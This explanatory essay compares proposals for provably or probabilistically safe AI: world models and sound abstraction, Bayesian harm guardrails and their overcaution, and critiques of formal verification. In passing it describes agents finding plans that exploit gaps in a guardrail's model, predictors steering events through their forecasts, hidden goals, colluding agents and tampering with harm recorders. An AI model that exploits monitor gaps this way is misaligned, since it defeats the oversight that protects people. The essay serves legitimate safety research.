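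But the thesis doesn't abandon breadth. Davidad wanted the models to cover "all the causal pathways" by which an AI system deployed for a particular task may cause harm. One of the thesis's sample specifications shows how far those pathways can extend. In words, it reads:

P(someone is harmed if the AI acts, and would not have been harmed if it did nothing) < 10⁻⁴

To check this, the verifier has to compare two versions of the future that differ only in whether the AI system acts. The "someone" could be anybody, so the model has to include every person the system might affect, however indirectly, and predict what would have happened to them without the system.

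The thesis's answer is a common language for connecting many models. In davidad's example, a lockdown changes the demand for electricity. An epidemic model could supply the grid model with a new range for demand, and neither team would have to understand the other's field in full. The language would let modellers define new kinds of thing as they needed them, rather than choose from a fixed list, because davidad agreed with the computer scientist Richard Sutton that the world's complexity is endless. ARIA has since moved the programme towards tools and cybersecurity, so this broader network of models remains mostly a plan.

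### Fine physics and coarse politics

A reader asked whether the Open Agency Architecture would have to simulate economics and politics as well as the hard sciences. Kolly, giving his own simplified account of davidad's view, replied that the model needs detailed physics and chemistry but only a coarser treatment of economics and politics, and that "we should not simulate millions of people".

Kolly starts from the requirement that the AI system must not hurt people with weapons, remove their oxygen or expose them to radiation. If mathematicians can define a boundary around each person, the verifier needs to check only that nothing harmful crosses it. Most of the relevant processes are physical and local. Kolly added that he would remain "a bit skeptical" until he saw the mathematical model of boundaries or a convincing prototype.

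Time limits are supposed to address the remaining difficulty by shortening the period the model has to predict, so that it doesn't need to forecast the economy ten years ahead, for example. The developers give the AI system a reward that turns negative after a deadline, so that it learns to finish its work and shut down. In Kolly and Segerie's example, the system that makes high-level plans has about a week, and the narrower systems that carry out each task have about a minute. People then review the results and decide whether to run the system again, change the requirements or improve the model.

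Harm that spreads through institutions is a hard test for this arrangement. Suppose an AI system manages an investment fund for a week and sells the fund's bonds in a medium-sized bank. Other investors notice, depositors withdraw their money, and the bank fails ten days later, even though the AI system stopped at its deadline. A hospital that kept its money there cannot pay its suppliers, and patients die. Nothing crossed anybody's physical boundary during the week, and a perfect model of chemistry would not have helped.

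To catch this, the verifier has to follow the consequences for months after the system shuts down, and the model has to include depositors. A coarse model might treat a bank run as possible after any large sale. The proof would then fail for almost every policy that sells bonds, making the system useless for managing a fund. If the coarse model left out bank runs, the proof would succeed and the patients would still die. A useful model has to distinguish dangerous sales from harmless ones, which requires quite a lot of detail about banks.

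Weekly review helps when the damage appears quickly and can be undone. People could see the bank failing and refuse to let the system trade again. Review helps less with a new law, a war or a finished factory. A short deadline is also hard to reconcile with an ambitious task. Davidad's original post suggested a limit of "some number of decades" for the top-level system, far longer than a week. If the system instead pursues the same goal through hundreds of weekly plans, their effects accumulate, and somebody has to judge the whole sequence.

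The specification may still require the model to include politics. Davidad told Kolly and Segerie that protecting boundaries would prevent deaths from violence and pandemics, but not from cancer, which develops inside the boundary. Whether a border dispute becomes a war and how an epidemic spreads both depend on governments. Kolly and Segerie also mention "a very persuasive chatbot" as one possible way of ending the acute risk period. A coarse model of society would be especially inadequate for a plan that works by persuading people.

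### Sound abstraction

A coarse model can support a proof about the real world if it is a sound abstraction of a more detailed one. A water tank gives a simple example. The detailed model records the depth of the water, from 0 to 100 centimetres, and the pipes can raise or lower it by at most 10 centimetres a minute. The coarse model records only whether the level is low (below 30), normal (30 to 70) or high (above 70), and allows these changes each minute:

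| Level now | Possible levels a minute later |
|---|---|
| Low | Low or normal |
| Normal | Low, normal or high |
| High | Normal or high |

Let f(x) be the set of depths the tank can reach one minute after depth x. Let a(x) be the label for depth x, and let g give the labels that the coarse model allows next. The abstraction is sound if, for every depth x,

a(f(x)) ⊆ g(a(x)).

The left side gives the labels the real tank can have after running for a minute. The right side gives the labels the table allows, based on the tank's label at the start. Every label on the left must also be on the right. For example, a tank at a depth of 65 centimetres can reach any depth from 55 to 75, which is normal or high, and the table allows both.

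The table also allows things that the real tank can't do. It lets the level go from low to high in two minutes, but the water would have to rise more than 40 centimetres, which takes more than four minutes. Such extra possibilities can cause false alarms but don't make a proof of safety wrong, whereas omitting a real possibility can. If an engineer deleted "high" from the middle row because nobody had seen the tank rise that far, they could use the coarse model to prove that a tank starting at normal never gets high, even though the real tank can.

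Dalrymple and colleagues give a more general definition that includes probabilities. A sound abstraction consists of a set of abstract states, a relation a that links each detailed state to its abstract descriptions, and a rule g for how the abstract states change, such that

f ; a ≼ a ; g,

where the semicolon means "and then" and ≼ means roughly "allows no more than". The tank shows why davidad wanted sets of probabilities. Suppose every change between −10 and +10 centimetres is equally likely. From a depth of 70 the chance of being high a minute later is one half, and from a depth of 50 it is zero, yet both depths have the label "normal". No single probability is right for that label, so the coarse model has to give a range from zero to one half.

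Sound abstractions can be stacked. If g is a sound abstraction of f, and h is a sound abstraction of g through a second relation b, then

f ; a ; b ≼ a ; g ; b ≼ a ; b ; h,

so h is a sound abstraction of f as well. This is how somebody could, in principle, connect an engineering model to physical law without ever simulating the whole machine atom by atom. Dalrymple and colleagues compare the method to the way scientists treat fluids as made of molecules, molecules as made of atoms, and atoms as made of elementary particles. For the tank, the links might look like this:

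| Detailed model | Simpler model | What somebody has to prove | When the link fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electrons and atomic nuclei | Molecules that attract and repel each other | The simplified forces stay within a stated error | Nuclear reactions |
| Water molecules | A fluid with density, pressure and viscosity | Averages over many molecules stay close to the fluid equations | Freezing or boiling |
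| Fluid in pipes | A single depth | Pressure and pipe width limit the change to 10 centimetres a minute | A burst pipe, or a person with a bucket |
| Depth | Low, normal or high | The condition for the table above | A depth outside the range from 0 to 100 |

Each link needs its own proof, though engineers usually rely on measurements for most links. Each link also holds only under certain conditions. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore want the specification to require that the AI system never push the world outside the conditions in which the theories are accurate. For the tank, that would include keeping the water from freezing. They believe current physics is good enough, though critics dispute that. They name the immense computational complexity of producing and verifying such models as a main challenge.

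Nobody has a chain of proofs that leads from molecules to the decisions of the person with the bucket, let alone to those of a bank. The part of a near-complete model that covers people and institutions would need some other justification, such as allowing for every action a person might take.

### Cheaper than the Large Hadron Collider?

Kolly and Segerie report that davidad agreed the simulation would be one of humanity's most significant scientific projects, but believed it would cost less than the Large Hadron Collider, CERN's particle accelerator, which cost several billion dollars. Kolly and Segerie don't give an itemised estimate for the simulation.

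Kolly and Segerie are optimistic mainly because they expect AI to write most of the model. Humans have already made Microsoft Flight Simulator and The Sims, and at some point AI systems will be able to program games like these quickly. Kolly and Segerie think that extracting the relevant science from two million papers would be only a bit harder. The comparison is weak because a proof depends on the model being right even in parts nobody inspects, while a game only has to look convincing.

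Measuring what the papers leave out, reconciling theories, running the simulation and finding the proofs would probably take more resources than reading the papers. If a human expert spent ten minutes on each of the two million papers, the reading would take about 330,000 hours, or roughly 200 years of full-time work, which a large organisation could manage.

One commenter on the explanation found it very implausible that a good enough simulation would be as easy to make as the accelerator. He doubted that anyone could use the approach to build and run a provably safe robot factory, which he considered about the least a useful AI system should be able to do.

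Another commenter there asked about a much smaller guarantee, that a computer screen correctly shows which program is running. An AI system might defeat it with a "zero-day", a software flaw that defenders don't yet know about. The model might then have to include every unknown flaw, or the builders might have to verify all the hardware and software. If verified computers cost much more than ordinary ones, the estimate is already doubtful. A possible answer is to reject any action that the model can't show to be free of such exploits. The builders then don't have to find every flaw, but the system may have very few actions left.

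Chemistry has a similar problem. Kolly and Segerie write that "we only need to model quantum chemistry and higher levels", and a reader with years of experience in such simulations objected to the word "only". Researchers still can't reliably predict from quantum simulations whether a material will be a superconductor, and simulating even a cube one nanometre across can take hundreds of processor cores several days. Sound abstractions might make many of these calculations unnecessary, but an AI system that designs new materials would work where simple approximations are least reliable.

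The project would require more than funding. Kolly and Segerie expect that the major AI companies would have to stop developing larger models for at least a year. Reviewers would also be scarce at first, since Vanessa Kosoy, who helped develop infra-Bayesianism, claimed that only three people fully understood her main series of articles on it.

Nobody has tested the estimate. According to a later review posted under the explanation, ARIA's programme received about 74 million dollars over four years, a small fraction of what the accelerator cost. The explanation had proposed starting with a toy version, an infra-Bayesian "Super Mario". About two years later, a co-author said the lack of any such prototype was his main reason for not recommending this kind of plan to policymakers.

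### Joining local models in the Gaia Network

The Gaia Network, proposed in December 2023, would cover a broad range of subjects without a central project. Its designers compare it to the World Wide Web, with models in place of pages. Each model describes a particular thing, such as one farm, or a class of things, such as all farms. People who know a subject publish models of it and connect them to models of related subjects. When there are several models of the same thing, users choose the one that predicts best. Someone planning to change a crop could ask the network what would probably happen to the soil, the harvest and the local water supply.

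The designers had tested part of the idea in a pilot for farmers and environmental projects, which need to show buyers of carbon credits how much carbon their soil has captured. The pilot left out the system of payments for knowledge and the method for deciding which models to trust, both of which a large network would need.

Unlike davidad's Open Agency Architecture, the network doesn't require a formal account of how its models fit together. Each local model makes predictions, recommends actions and corrects itself when the results arrive, and the models exchange messages about what they have learned. A company can start much more easily, by building one useful model and connecting it to others later, but the network gives up the proof that the Open Agency Architecture aims to provide. The network's designers hoped it could become equally formal if the necessary mathematics were developed.

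A broad model built by joining accurate local models can still be wrong. Suppose a thousand farms each have an accurate model that takes the price of soybeans as given. Each model predicts that soybeans will earn more than maize, so all the farmers switch to soybeans, and the price collapses. Each prediction was right for its own farm as long as the other farms didn't change. To predict the collapse, the combined model needs to include a model of the market that receives the farms' plans before anyone plants, and somebody has to realise that this connection is missing.

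## The case for broad learned theories with stated uncertainty

Scientist AI would rely on a learning system to find missing connections, such as the soybean market that links a thousand farms. It would get its breadth from many partial theories learned from data on a wide range of subjects, so nobody would have to build one complete simulation.

### Sampling theories and averaging their answers

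The weight of each theory is its posterior. Bengio and colleagues define it in their 2025 paper as proportional to a product of two numbers:

P(τ | D) ∝ P(τ) × P(D | τ)

Here τ is a theory and D is the data. P(D | τ) measures how well the theory fits the data. P(τ) is the prior, the theory's weight before any data arrive, and it roughly halves with each extra bit needed to write the theory down. If two theories fit equally well and one is ten bits longer, the longer one gets about a thousandth of the other's weight.

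Nobody can list every theory and average their answers with these weights, so a neural network would learn to sample theories in proportion to their posteriors. A theory with a posterior of 0.3 would turn up in about 30 of every 100 samples, and a plain average over the samples would approximate the weighted average over all theories. Bengio and colleagues propose using generative flow networks, which learn to generate objects in proportion to a score. The score here is the product above, which can be computed for one theory without listing the others. Ordinary training often settles on one of several explanations that fit equally well, which makes the network's predictions overconfident.

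At the time of the 2025 paper, researchers had tried these methods only on domain-specific theories short enough for a network much smaller than a frontier model to generate.

A theory in the collection can have a limited range. No computer can work out what quantum mechanics implies for a living cell, so a biological theory that ignores the quantum details would predict better in practice and be given more weight for questions about cells. Bengio and colleagues expect theories in physics, chemistry and biology to each cover a different part of the world, much as they do in human science.

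The theories also have to apply to things that haven't happened yet. In their 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues require that every future event follow a causal mechanism that also operated in the past. A theory of how molecules bind, learned from existing drugs, could then apply to a new drug. The requirement is reasonable for chemistry but harder to defend for people's reactions to a technology that is new to them.

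Finding the right theories is another difficulty. Bengio and colleagues compare the search to a visually impaired person trying to find all the world's mountains with only an altimeter. Experience helps the person guess where to look, but they can never be sure that they have found every peak. The proposed remedy is to give the system all existing scientific theories as hypotheses, so that it at least misses nothing scientists have already thought of. This helps least with new chemicals and machines, which may have effects that no scientist has considered.

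### When an alarming theory is missing

A guardrail would use the same average to estimate harm. If x is a proposed action in its context and H is the event that harm occurs, then

P(H | x, D) = Σ P(τ | D) × P(H | x, τ, D),

where the sum runs over all theories τ.

Suppose an agent proposes to spray a new fungicide on a field. Harm means that somebody nearby becomes seriously ill, and the guardrail's limit is 0.5 per cent. Three theories are consistent with the data:

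| Theory | Posterior | Probability of harm | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| The fungicide breaks down harmlessly within days | 0.90 | 0.001 | 0.0009 |
| It breaks down slowly and may reach a well | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.0018 |
| Soil bacteria turn it into a poison | 0.01 | 0.8 | 0.0080 |

The contributions add up to about 1.07 per cent, so the guardrail blocks the spraying. The theory about bacteria has only 1 per cent of the weight but accounts for three-quarters of the estimate.

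Now suppose the system has no theory involving soil bacteria. The other two posteriors rescale to about 0.909 and 0.091, the average falls to about 0.27 per cent, and the guardrail approves the spraying, although the fungicide is as dangerous as before. The system also appears more certain, because its remaining theories disagree much less about the risk. Its stated uncertainty covers only disagreement among the theories it has, so a world model that is too narrow can make a dangerous action look safe.

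An omission can also make an action look worse. Without the first theory, the average would be 9.8 per cent. But an agent that searches for plans the guardrail will approve tends to find the omissions that lower the estimate.

A designer might reserve some weight for theories that nobody has thought of and assume that these all predict harm. With only the first two theories in the system, the spraying would pass if the reserve were at most about 0.23 per cent. A reserve above 0.5 per cent would block every action, however harmless. The designer would therefore have to justify a claim about how complete the list of theories is, to within a fraction of a per cent.

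Narrow data can have the same effect as a missing theory. If every laboratory test of the fungicide used sterile soil, the theory about bacteria would fit the results no better than a theory without them. It would also be longer because of its extra clause, and a few more bits could reduce its posterior from 0.01 to 0.001. The average would then be about 0.35 per cent, and the spraying would pass even though the system had the right theory.

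Sampling adds a further risk, because it can miss an unlikely theory. If a theory has a posterior of 0.01, ten samples would miss it about 90 per cent of the time, and 500 samples less than 1 per cent of the time. With the Explainer in the 2026 design, far fewer samples could be enough, provided that its proposals include one about the bacteria.

### The Bayesian bound on harm

Averaging the harm estimates of many theories can hide one high estimate among many low ones. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, studied more cautious estimates. They imagine a committee of wise people whose theories fit the data equally well. One member is right, but nobody knows which. The right member may lose a vote, but if the committee adopts the highest estimate of harm from any member, its estimate cannot be lower than the right member's.

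The paper gives two ways to ignore implausible theories. The simpler one picks the theory with the largest product P(τ | D) × P(H | x, τ, D) and uses that theory's probability of harm. The table's last column gives these products for the fungicide example. The bacteria theory has the largest product, so the estimate is 80 per cent. Without that theory, the estimate would be 2 per cent. This is still above the limit of 0.5 per cent, but a guardrail with a limit of 5 per cent would then approve the spraying.

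The theorem for this method assumes that the observations are independent draws from one fixed distribution and that no two theories make identical predictions about them. Under these assumptions, the estimate never falls below the true probability of harm after some finite number of observations. The theorem doesn't give that number, so an operator can't use the theorem to tell whether the guardrail has enough data.

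An agent's own actions change the data it receives, so independence is unrealistic. The other method does without it. It ranks the theories by posterior and keeps a theory if its posterior is at least a fraction α of the combined posterior of itself and every theory ranked above it. The guardrail then uses the highest probability of harm among the theories that remain. For the fungicide, the choice of α matters enormously:

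| α | Theories kept | Estimated harm |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | Harmless breakdown | 0.1 per cent |
| 0.05 | Harmless breakdown, slow breakdown | 2 per cent |
| 0.005 | All three | 80 per cent |

The theorem for this method says how small α has to be. Let P(τ*) be the prior of the true theory and δ the chance of failure that the operator accepts. If α is less than δ × P(τ*), then with probability at least 1 − δ the estimate is never below the true probability of harm, at any time and for any action. The proof is short:

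1. Misleading data can lower the posterior of the true theory, but the expected value of one divided by that posterior never rises as data arrive.
2. The chance that this reciprocal ever grows by a factor of 1/δ is therefore at most δ. So with probability at least 1 − δ, the posterior of the true theory never falls below δ × P(τ*).
3. All the posteriors add up to one, so the method keeps any theory whose posterior is above α. It therefore keeps the true theory, and the highest estimate among the remaining theories cannot be lower than the true one.

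Both theorems assume that the list of candidates includes the true theory, meaning a correct account of the whole process that generates the data, and that its prior is above zero. So although they are meant to support learning from imperfect theories, they need one complete theory among the candidates. This requirement is still much weaker than the Open Agency Architecture's, because nobody has to write that theory, understand it or know which one it is. Both theorems also assume that the system calculates the posteriors correctly, whereas a neural network would only approximate them.

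A full theory of all the evidence would usually be too large to compute with, so Bengio and colleagues would like bounds that need only partial explanations, like those people use to consider what could go wrong before a risky decision. They treat this as an open problem. Their 2026 paper still requires at least one of the candidate causal models to be correct. They argue that this requirement is mild, because a theory may be a computer program of any length and every known scientific model can be written as one.

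However, admitting such long theories can make the guardrail overcautious. If the true theory takes 100 bits to write down, about a dozen characters of ordinary text, its prior is about 10⁻³⁰. For 95 per cent confidence, α would have to be below about 4 × 10⁻³². The guardrail would then keep almost every theory that the data had not ruled out, and some of those would predict disaster from almost any action. The 2024 paper lists overcaution as another open problem. One suggestion is for a human mentor to demonstrate harmless behaviour, which would give the system evidence against needlessly alarming theories.

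If the true theory is missing and the observations are independent, the posterior concentrates on the theories that come closest to predicting the data. Those theories can still be badly wrong about harm. In the sterile-soil case, a theory that leaves out bacteria could predict every laboratory result.

The list must also cover the instruments that record harm. Bengio and colleagues consider one theory of when harm occurs and another of when somebody records it. As long as the records are accurate, both make the same predictions, so no amount of data can separate them. With a small enough α, the guardrail keeps both. It can then block an agent that tries to disable the recorder, if such tampering is harmful under the theory of actual harm.

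### LawZero's results

Bengio and several of his co-authors work at LawZero, a Montreal organisation that is developing Scientist AI. They tested the cautious guardrails on a simulated slot machine with ten arms. The agent can see which of ten features each arm has, but a hidden list determines which features count. An arm's average reward is the number of its features that count, and each pull adds random noise. If a reward exceeds a threshold, the machine explodes and the episode ends, so the arms with the highest average rewards are also the most dangerous.

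There are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible hidden lists. Each one is a theory, and the agent starts with equal weight on all of them. An episode lasts at most 25 pulls, and the guardrail can forbid any arm whose estimated risk is above its limit. The researchers compared these guardrails over 10,000 episodes:

| Guardrail | Result |
|---|---|
| Uses the true theory, which a real guardrail wouldn't know | Almost no explosions at strict limits; many at a limit of 10 per cent per pull |
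| Averages over theories | No explosions at strict limits; frequent explosions at looser ones, and generally less reward than with the true theory |
| Highest estimate among plausible theories, α near 0 | Few explosions, but it rejected almost every action, so the agent earned little |
| Highest estimate among plausible theories, α near 1 | It rarely rejected an action, and explosions were frequent |
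| Largest product of posterior and harm | About as conservative as the guardrail with α near 0 |

With intermediate values of α, the cautious guardrail did about as well as the average, sometimes better and sometimes worse. Even the guardrail that was given the truth failed at the 10 per cent limit, because the risk accumulates over 25 pulls.

Since every theory has a prior of 1/1,024, the theorem guarantees 95 per cent confidence only if α is below about 0.00005. For larger values of α, the estimates were at least as high as the true risk much more often than the theorem guarantees. But for arms with a true risk of 50 per cent, a large α usually produced an estimate that was too low. The estimates did well overall because of the less dangerous arms, which matter less to a guardrail.

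The experiment provides evidence about caution but almost none about breadth, because the true theory is always among the 1,024 and the only domain is a game with one kind of harm. Researchers could test breadth by hiding one of the ten features from the guardrail and measuring how often it approved an explosive arm.

LawZero's 2026 paper is mainly theoretical. Its central theorem addresses a different danger, that training produces a Predictor which underestimates harm in a coordinated way across many questions. The theorem bounds the probability of this by C × R, where R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors at any level of training error before training begins, and C is the most that training can multiply that share. If R were one in a million and C were 100, the bound would be one in 10,000. Bengio and colleagues exclude harm from mistakes caused by too little data or computing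 power, such as a guardrail approving the fungicide because it has no theory about bacteria.

The paper also suggests experiments to test whether a Predictor would work across many fields. Outside mathematics and the formal sciences, most text contains people's claims and few direct measurements, so a Predictor might learn to estimate what is true in chemistry but only what people say in politics. Researchers could check whether its probabilities stay the same when they paraphrase or translate a statement, and whether it still separates claims from facts in fields where the data are mostly claims.

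Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, ran a related test on ordinary language models that covers more subjects. It matters here because LawZero's short-term plan is to build a guardrail by fine-tuning an existing frontier model. Potash asked seven models for the probability of an event, of each hidden explanation, and of the event given each explanation. If a model is coherent, its probability for the event equals the average of its probabilities for the event given each explanation, weighted by the probabilities of the explanations. Each model answered the same 1,590 prompts, which covered the reliability of news sources, equipment faults, tables of causes and outcomes, and claims that depend on several linked facts.

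OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 came closest, with average gaps of 1.5 and 1.9 percentage points. Potash mostly measured the gaps in log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p). On this scale, a move from 1 to 2 per cent is about as large as one from 33 to 50. Four models had inconsistencies that persisted when he reworded the questions, though GPT-6.1 Sol's were small. The inconsistencies were worst for linked claims with evidence described only in words. Claude Haiku 5.5's average gap there was 0.80, equivalent to almost 20 percentage points near 50 per cent, compared with 0.11 for equipment faults described in words. In every model, larger gaps went with larger errors, so a guardrail could use them as a warning.

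These results suggest that the best current models can already average over explanations fairly consistently. But Potash supplied the possible explanations, so the models didn't have to think of them. A model that had never heard of soil bacteria could be perfectly coherent about the other two theories. He also kept the probabilities of events and explanations between 10 and 90 per cent, whereas the fungicide decision depends on a limit of half a per cent and an explanation with a probability of 1 per cent.

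### Research aids and guardrails

A research aid can report that it is uncertain. If a biologist asks whether a protein causes a disease and the system's theories disagree, it can give a probability near 50 per cent and suggest an experiment to distinguish between them. If the correct theory is missing, the biologist may waste some months, but a surprising result will show that something is wrong. The system needs a model of proteins, the disease and the laboratory's instruments, but not of unrelated subjects such as banking.

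This tolerance ends when a proposed experiment could itself be dangerous. If a system suggests making a new virus to test a theory, it needs a guardrail to assess what would happen if the virus escaped.

A guardrail must judge every action its client proposes, so it can't choose its questions. In the 2026 design it can decline to give a prediction, which may trigger a safe fallback, but if it does this whenever an action is unfamiliar, the client becomes useless. It also has to recognise that the action is unfamiliar. In the fungicide example without the bacteria, both remaining theories seem to cover the spraying, so the guardrail might not recognise it as unfamiliar.

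Refusing to act can cause harm too. When a power station fails, a controller that waits for permission may allow a blackout. Bengio and colleagues therefore compare the log-odds of harm if the system releases an output with the log-odds if it abstains, and block the output if the difference exceeds a threshold. If acting carries a 2 per cent risk and abstaining a 1 per cent risk, the log-odds differ by about 0.7. The comparison is sensible, but it requires the model to predict the consequences of abstaining as well as acting.

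How broad a guardrail must be depends on the AI system it guards. Bengio and colleagues say the guardrail must be at least as cognitively capable as that system, since a more capable system could find ways around it. The same applies to breadth, since the guardrail may approve a route to harm that the system can find but that none of the guardrail's theories includes.

One way to reduce this burden is to narrow the agent. The 2025 paper recommends giving agents narrow knowledge to limit the danger they pose. Developers could train an agent on a limited dataset or distil it from a general model, by training a smaller model to copy the general one's performance on a single task. They could also restrict its actions, for example to driving a car or running a drug-discovery robot, and let it plan only a short time ahead. Bengio and colleagues think such agents might be safe enough if their capabilities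 are sufficiently limited, but warn that several of them could collude.

Narrowing the client's model doesn't narrow what its guardrail must predict by the same amount, because the client's actions may have effects far beyond what that model covers. A drug-discovery robot that models only chemistry can still make a poison, so its guardrail must predict how poisons affect people. Restricting the robot to a list of known compounds would help more, because it would limit the effects of its actions.

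### A predictor that models its own influence

Critics of question-answering AI object that its answers affect the world, so a broad enough predictor may gain a way to steer events. Suppose it publishes the probability that a bank will fail this month. If the published figure is above 50 per cent, depositors withdraw their money and the bank fails with probability 90 per cent. Otherwise it fails with probability 5 per cent. Both 90 and 5 per cent would be accurate forecasts once published, so choosing which one to publish helps decide whether the bank fails. A narrow model that included the bank's loans but not the forecast's readers would give only one answer.

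Bengio and colleagues reply that modelling this influence doesn't require a preference about how to use it. Their disinterested Predictor only estimates what would happen if the system published each figure. Separate code then chooses between the consistent forecasts, using written criteria that people can audit. According to *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026), a mathematical study of predictors whose forecasts affect events, treating a forecast as an intervention differs from treating it as evidence only if the predictor models the process that generates its own reports.

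A broad class of theories may also include some that fit the data but encode hidden goals. In the 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues expect such theories to receive less weight because the hidden goals require extra computation that doesn't help explain the data. They acknowledge that this threat needs more research.

The 2025 paper also offers a way to leave the predictor out of its own model, by asking what would happen if nobody read the answer. This works for a research aid when its forecasts don't affect their subject, such as a comet's orbit. It doesn't work for a guardrail that determines whether to release the bank forecast, because that decision depends on what depositors will do when they read it.

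## The case that no adequate model can be built

Sceptics doubt that anyone can model things such as depositors' reactions to a forecast well enough to support a guarantee. Andrew Dickson argued for this view in detail in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* in August 2024. He agrees that proofs make software more reliable, but he expects no strong proofs in the near term about what AI systems will do in the physical world.

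### Missing rules, poor measurements and complex threats

A proof deduces its conclusion from rules, and Dickson argues that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of rules. A proof about a machine therefore applies only to a simplified description of it. For example, engineers verified that the Perseverance rover's software would not fail because of bugs during its 2021 landing on Mars. Their proof didn't cover the landing itself, or even a defective transistor in the rover's computer. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and an analysis Dickson cites attributes roughly a fifth of the risk to software. On those figures, perfect software would reduce the failure rate only from about 50 to about 40 per cent.

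Rowhammer, an attack on computer memory, shows the danger of leaving a rule out of a model. By reading certain memory cells over and over, an attacker can flip bits in neighbouring cells and extract secret keys. In the usual digital model of a memory chip, reading one cell never changes another, so a proof based on that model would wrongly rule out the attack. Steve Omohundro, who defends provable safety, cites Rowhammer as a reason to model the chip's electrical behaviour too. That would deal with this attack, but engineers can only model effects they know about.

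Even with complete rules, a prediction needs the system's starting state. Dickson describes how Google scientists spent years mapping about a millionth of a human brain. The map was 1.4 petabytes, and people still had to correct it by hand. A map of a whole brain at that resolution would need about 1.4 million petabytes, and it would show how the neurons connect but not what they were doing at any given moment. This objection is strongest where small errors grow quickly. If an error doubles every day, measuring the starting state a thousand times more precisely extends the prediction by only about ten days.

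Dickson's third argument is that the most serious threats are too complex to model. He claims that predicting precisely how a new virus will affect people requires simulating the virus and a human body over several years. In 2022, researchers simulated 20 minutes of activity in one very simple cell with about two billion atoms. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, so simulating it for one year would involve about a billion billion times as much cell activity. If computing power doubled every year, reaching that scale would take about 60 years, even if human cells were no larger than the simulated one.

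That calculation applies only to one method. A virologist doesn't need to simulate a single cell to predict that smallpox would kill people. Showing that an unfamiliar virus is harmless is much harder, because the virologist must rule out every way it could cause disease. A safety guarantee needs this harder kind of prediction.

Faster computers would help less with Dickson's other example, a chatbot that must not spread misinformation. The user might post the chatbot's answer online, put it in a political speech or email it to a stranger, so the developers don't know whose minds to model. They would also struggle to write the specification, since a genuine photograph shown out of context can mislead people.

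A supporter of guaranteed-safe AI replied that a guarantee can bound the probability of harm without reducing it to zero. Dickson answered that a 1 per cent chance of making a pathogen is still far too high. He is right, since a machine with that risk on every order would almost certainly make a pathogen within a thousand orders, but a bound of one in a billion would be valuable. Dickson also argued that a model good enough for 50 per cent confidence would probably need almost as much detail as one for near certainty, but this is a conjecture, and he invited counterexamples.

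### The dispute over known physics

Omohundro replied that physicists already have complete rules for everyday purposes. He cited *The Quantum Field Theory on Which the Everyday World Supervenes*, in which the physicist Sean Carroll argues that the Standard Model of particle physics and general relativity together account for everything in ordinary human experience. The claim excludes black holes, neutron stars, the early universe and energies above 10¹¹ electronvolts. Chemical bonds involve less than 10 electronvolts, so chemistry is far below that limit. Dalrymple and colleagues also cite Carroll to support models based on physical law.

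One critic offered to bet against the claim, pointing out that some cosmic rays exceed the energy limit. Omohundro answered that an adversary would find it extremely difficult to produce particles with such energies. The critic also argued that a conflict between theory and observation could go unnoticed, because nobody can calculate what the Standard Model implies for turbulence or most manufacturing processes. Astronomers could likewise have mistaken the small errors in Newton's theory for noise until they had a better theory.

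Another participant also had doubts about formal verification but defended Carroll, arguing that the known laws would give the right freezing point for water if computing power were unlimited. Two very different measurements of a basic constant of electromagnetism agree to about one part in 100 million, and any new effect large enough to change how water behaves would probably have shown up in precise experiments on atoms.

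The critic also argued that the laws of physics alone don't provide a usable model. A physicist who knew only quantum field theory and had never seen water freeze could not predict the forms of ice that appear under high pressure. Scientists choose different approximations for optical fibres, fluids and semiconductors, and they rely on experiments to find out which ones work.

Omohundro and Carroll's other defenders give good reasons to think that a safety guarantee is unlikely to fail because of an unknown law of physics. But the critics show that knowing the laws doesn't make biology computable. Carroll's paper is compatible with this, since it claims only that physicists understand one level of reality in a limited range of conditions. Dickson's argument about missing rules is therefore weak when applied to fundamental physics, but strong when applied to usable rules at the level where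 harm occurs, such as those for how a virus spreads through the body.

Omohundro also pointed out that proving something about a system doesn't always require simulating it. Take a frictionless mass on a spring. If m is the mass, k the stiffness of the spring, x the distance from the resting point and v the speed, the energy

E = ½mv² + ½kx²

never changes. The first term cannot be negative, so the distance can never exceed √(2E/k). With a stiffness of 200 newtons per metre and one joule of energy, the mass stays within 10 centimetres of its resting point forever, and nobody has to calculate where it will be at any particular time.

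This is a good answer to the claim that every guarantee needs a complete simulation. It works when a simple quantity limits what the system can do, but a commenter doubted that complex minds built from neural networks have one. Omohundro agreed that the behaviour of intelligent systems would be hard to predict in detail, and proposed constraining them instead.

He was less convincing when he appealed to Gödel's completeness theorem, which he took to mean that every safety property a system really has can be formally proved. The theorem guarantees proofs only for statements that hold in every possible world where the axioms are true. A vaccine may be safe because of a feature of the immune system that nobody has discovered. If the axioms leave out that feature, they allow worlds in which the vaccine is dangerous, so its safety can't be proved from them.

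The practical disagreement is narrower than the argument about physics suggests. Omohundro would require DNA synthesis machines to refuse any sequence without a digital signature from an approved body. He said that he wasn't proposing to work out which sequences are harmless. Engineers might prove that a machine checks signatures, but a committee of scientists would still have to judge whether each sequence is harmless.

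### Matching the model to the world

In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing library, objects to the framework. He distinguishes the properties people want, the specification of what a system does, its implementation, and the reality people care about. Each gap between them creates difficulty. A proof can show that an implementation meets its specification, but someone still has to show that the specification matches reality.

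He therefore thinks that adding a world model has "just moved" the original safety problem "around a bit". Instead of being convinced that the AI system is safe, people now have to be convinced that the world model is accurate enough, which may be just as hard. The gap is especially wide in biology, where he says scientists don't know what about 40 per cent of human RNA does.

In 2024 a container ship lost power and hit the Francis Scott Key Bridge in Baltimore, which collapsed, killing six people. Omohundro presented the accident as a case for provable engineering. A commenter asked how anyone could prove that a ship won't lose power. The calculation is hopeless at the level of basic physics and trivial at the level of a circuit diagram, where power sources never fail. The engineer has to choose a model somewhere in between, and no proof within that model can show that the choice was right.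 Omohundro proposed bounding the probability of physical failures and designing systems that limit the damage, such as an anchor that drops automatically when the power fails.

Dickson adds that even an accurate model may describe a different machine from the one in use. A buyer who receives a valid proof about a DNA synthesiser still has to know that their machine has the same circuits as the one in the proof, with no defects or hidden back doors. Someone using a chatbot over the internet cannot inspect the computer running it. Dickson concludes that guarantees about physical systems will need intensive and continuous inspections.

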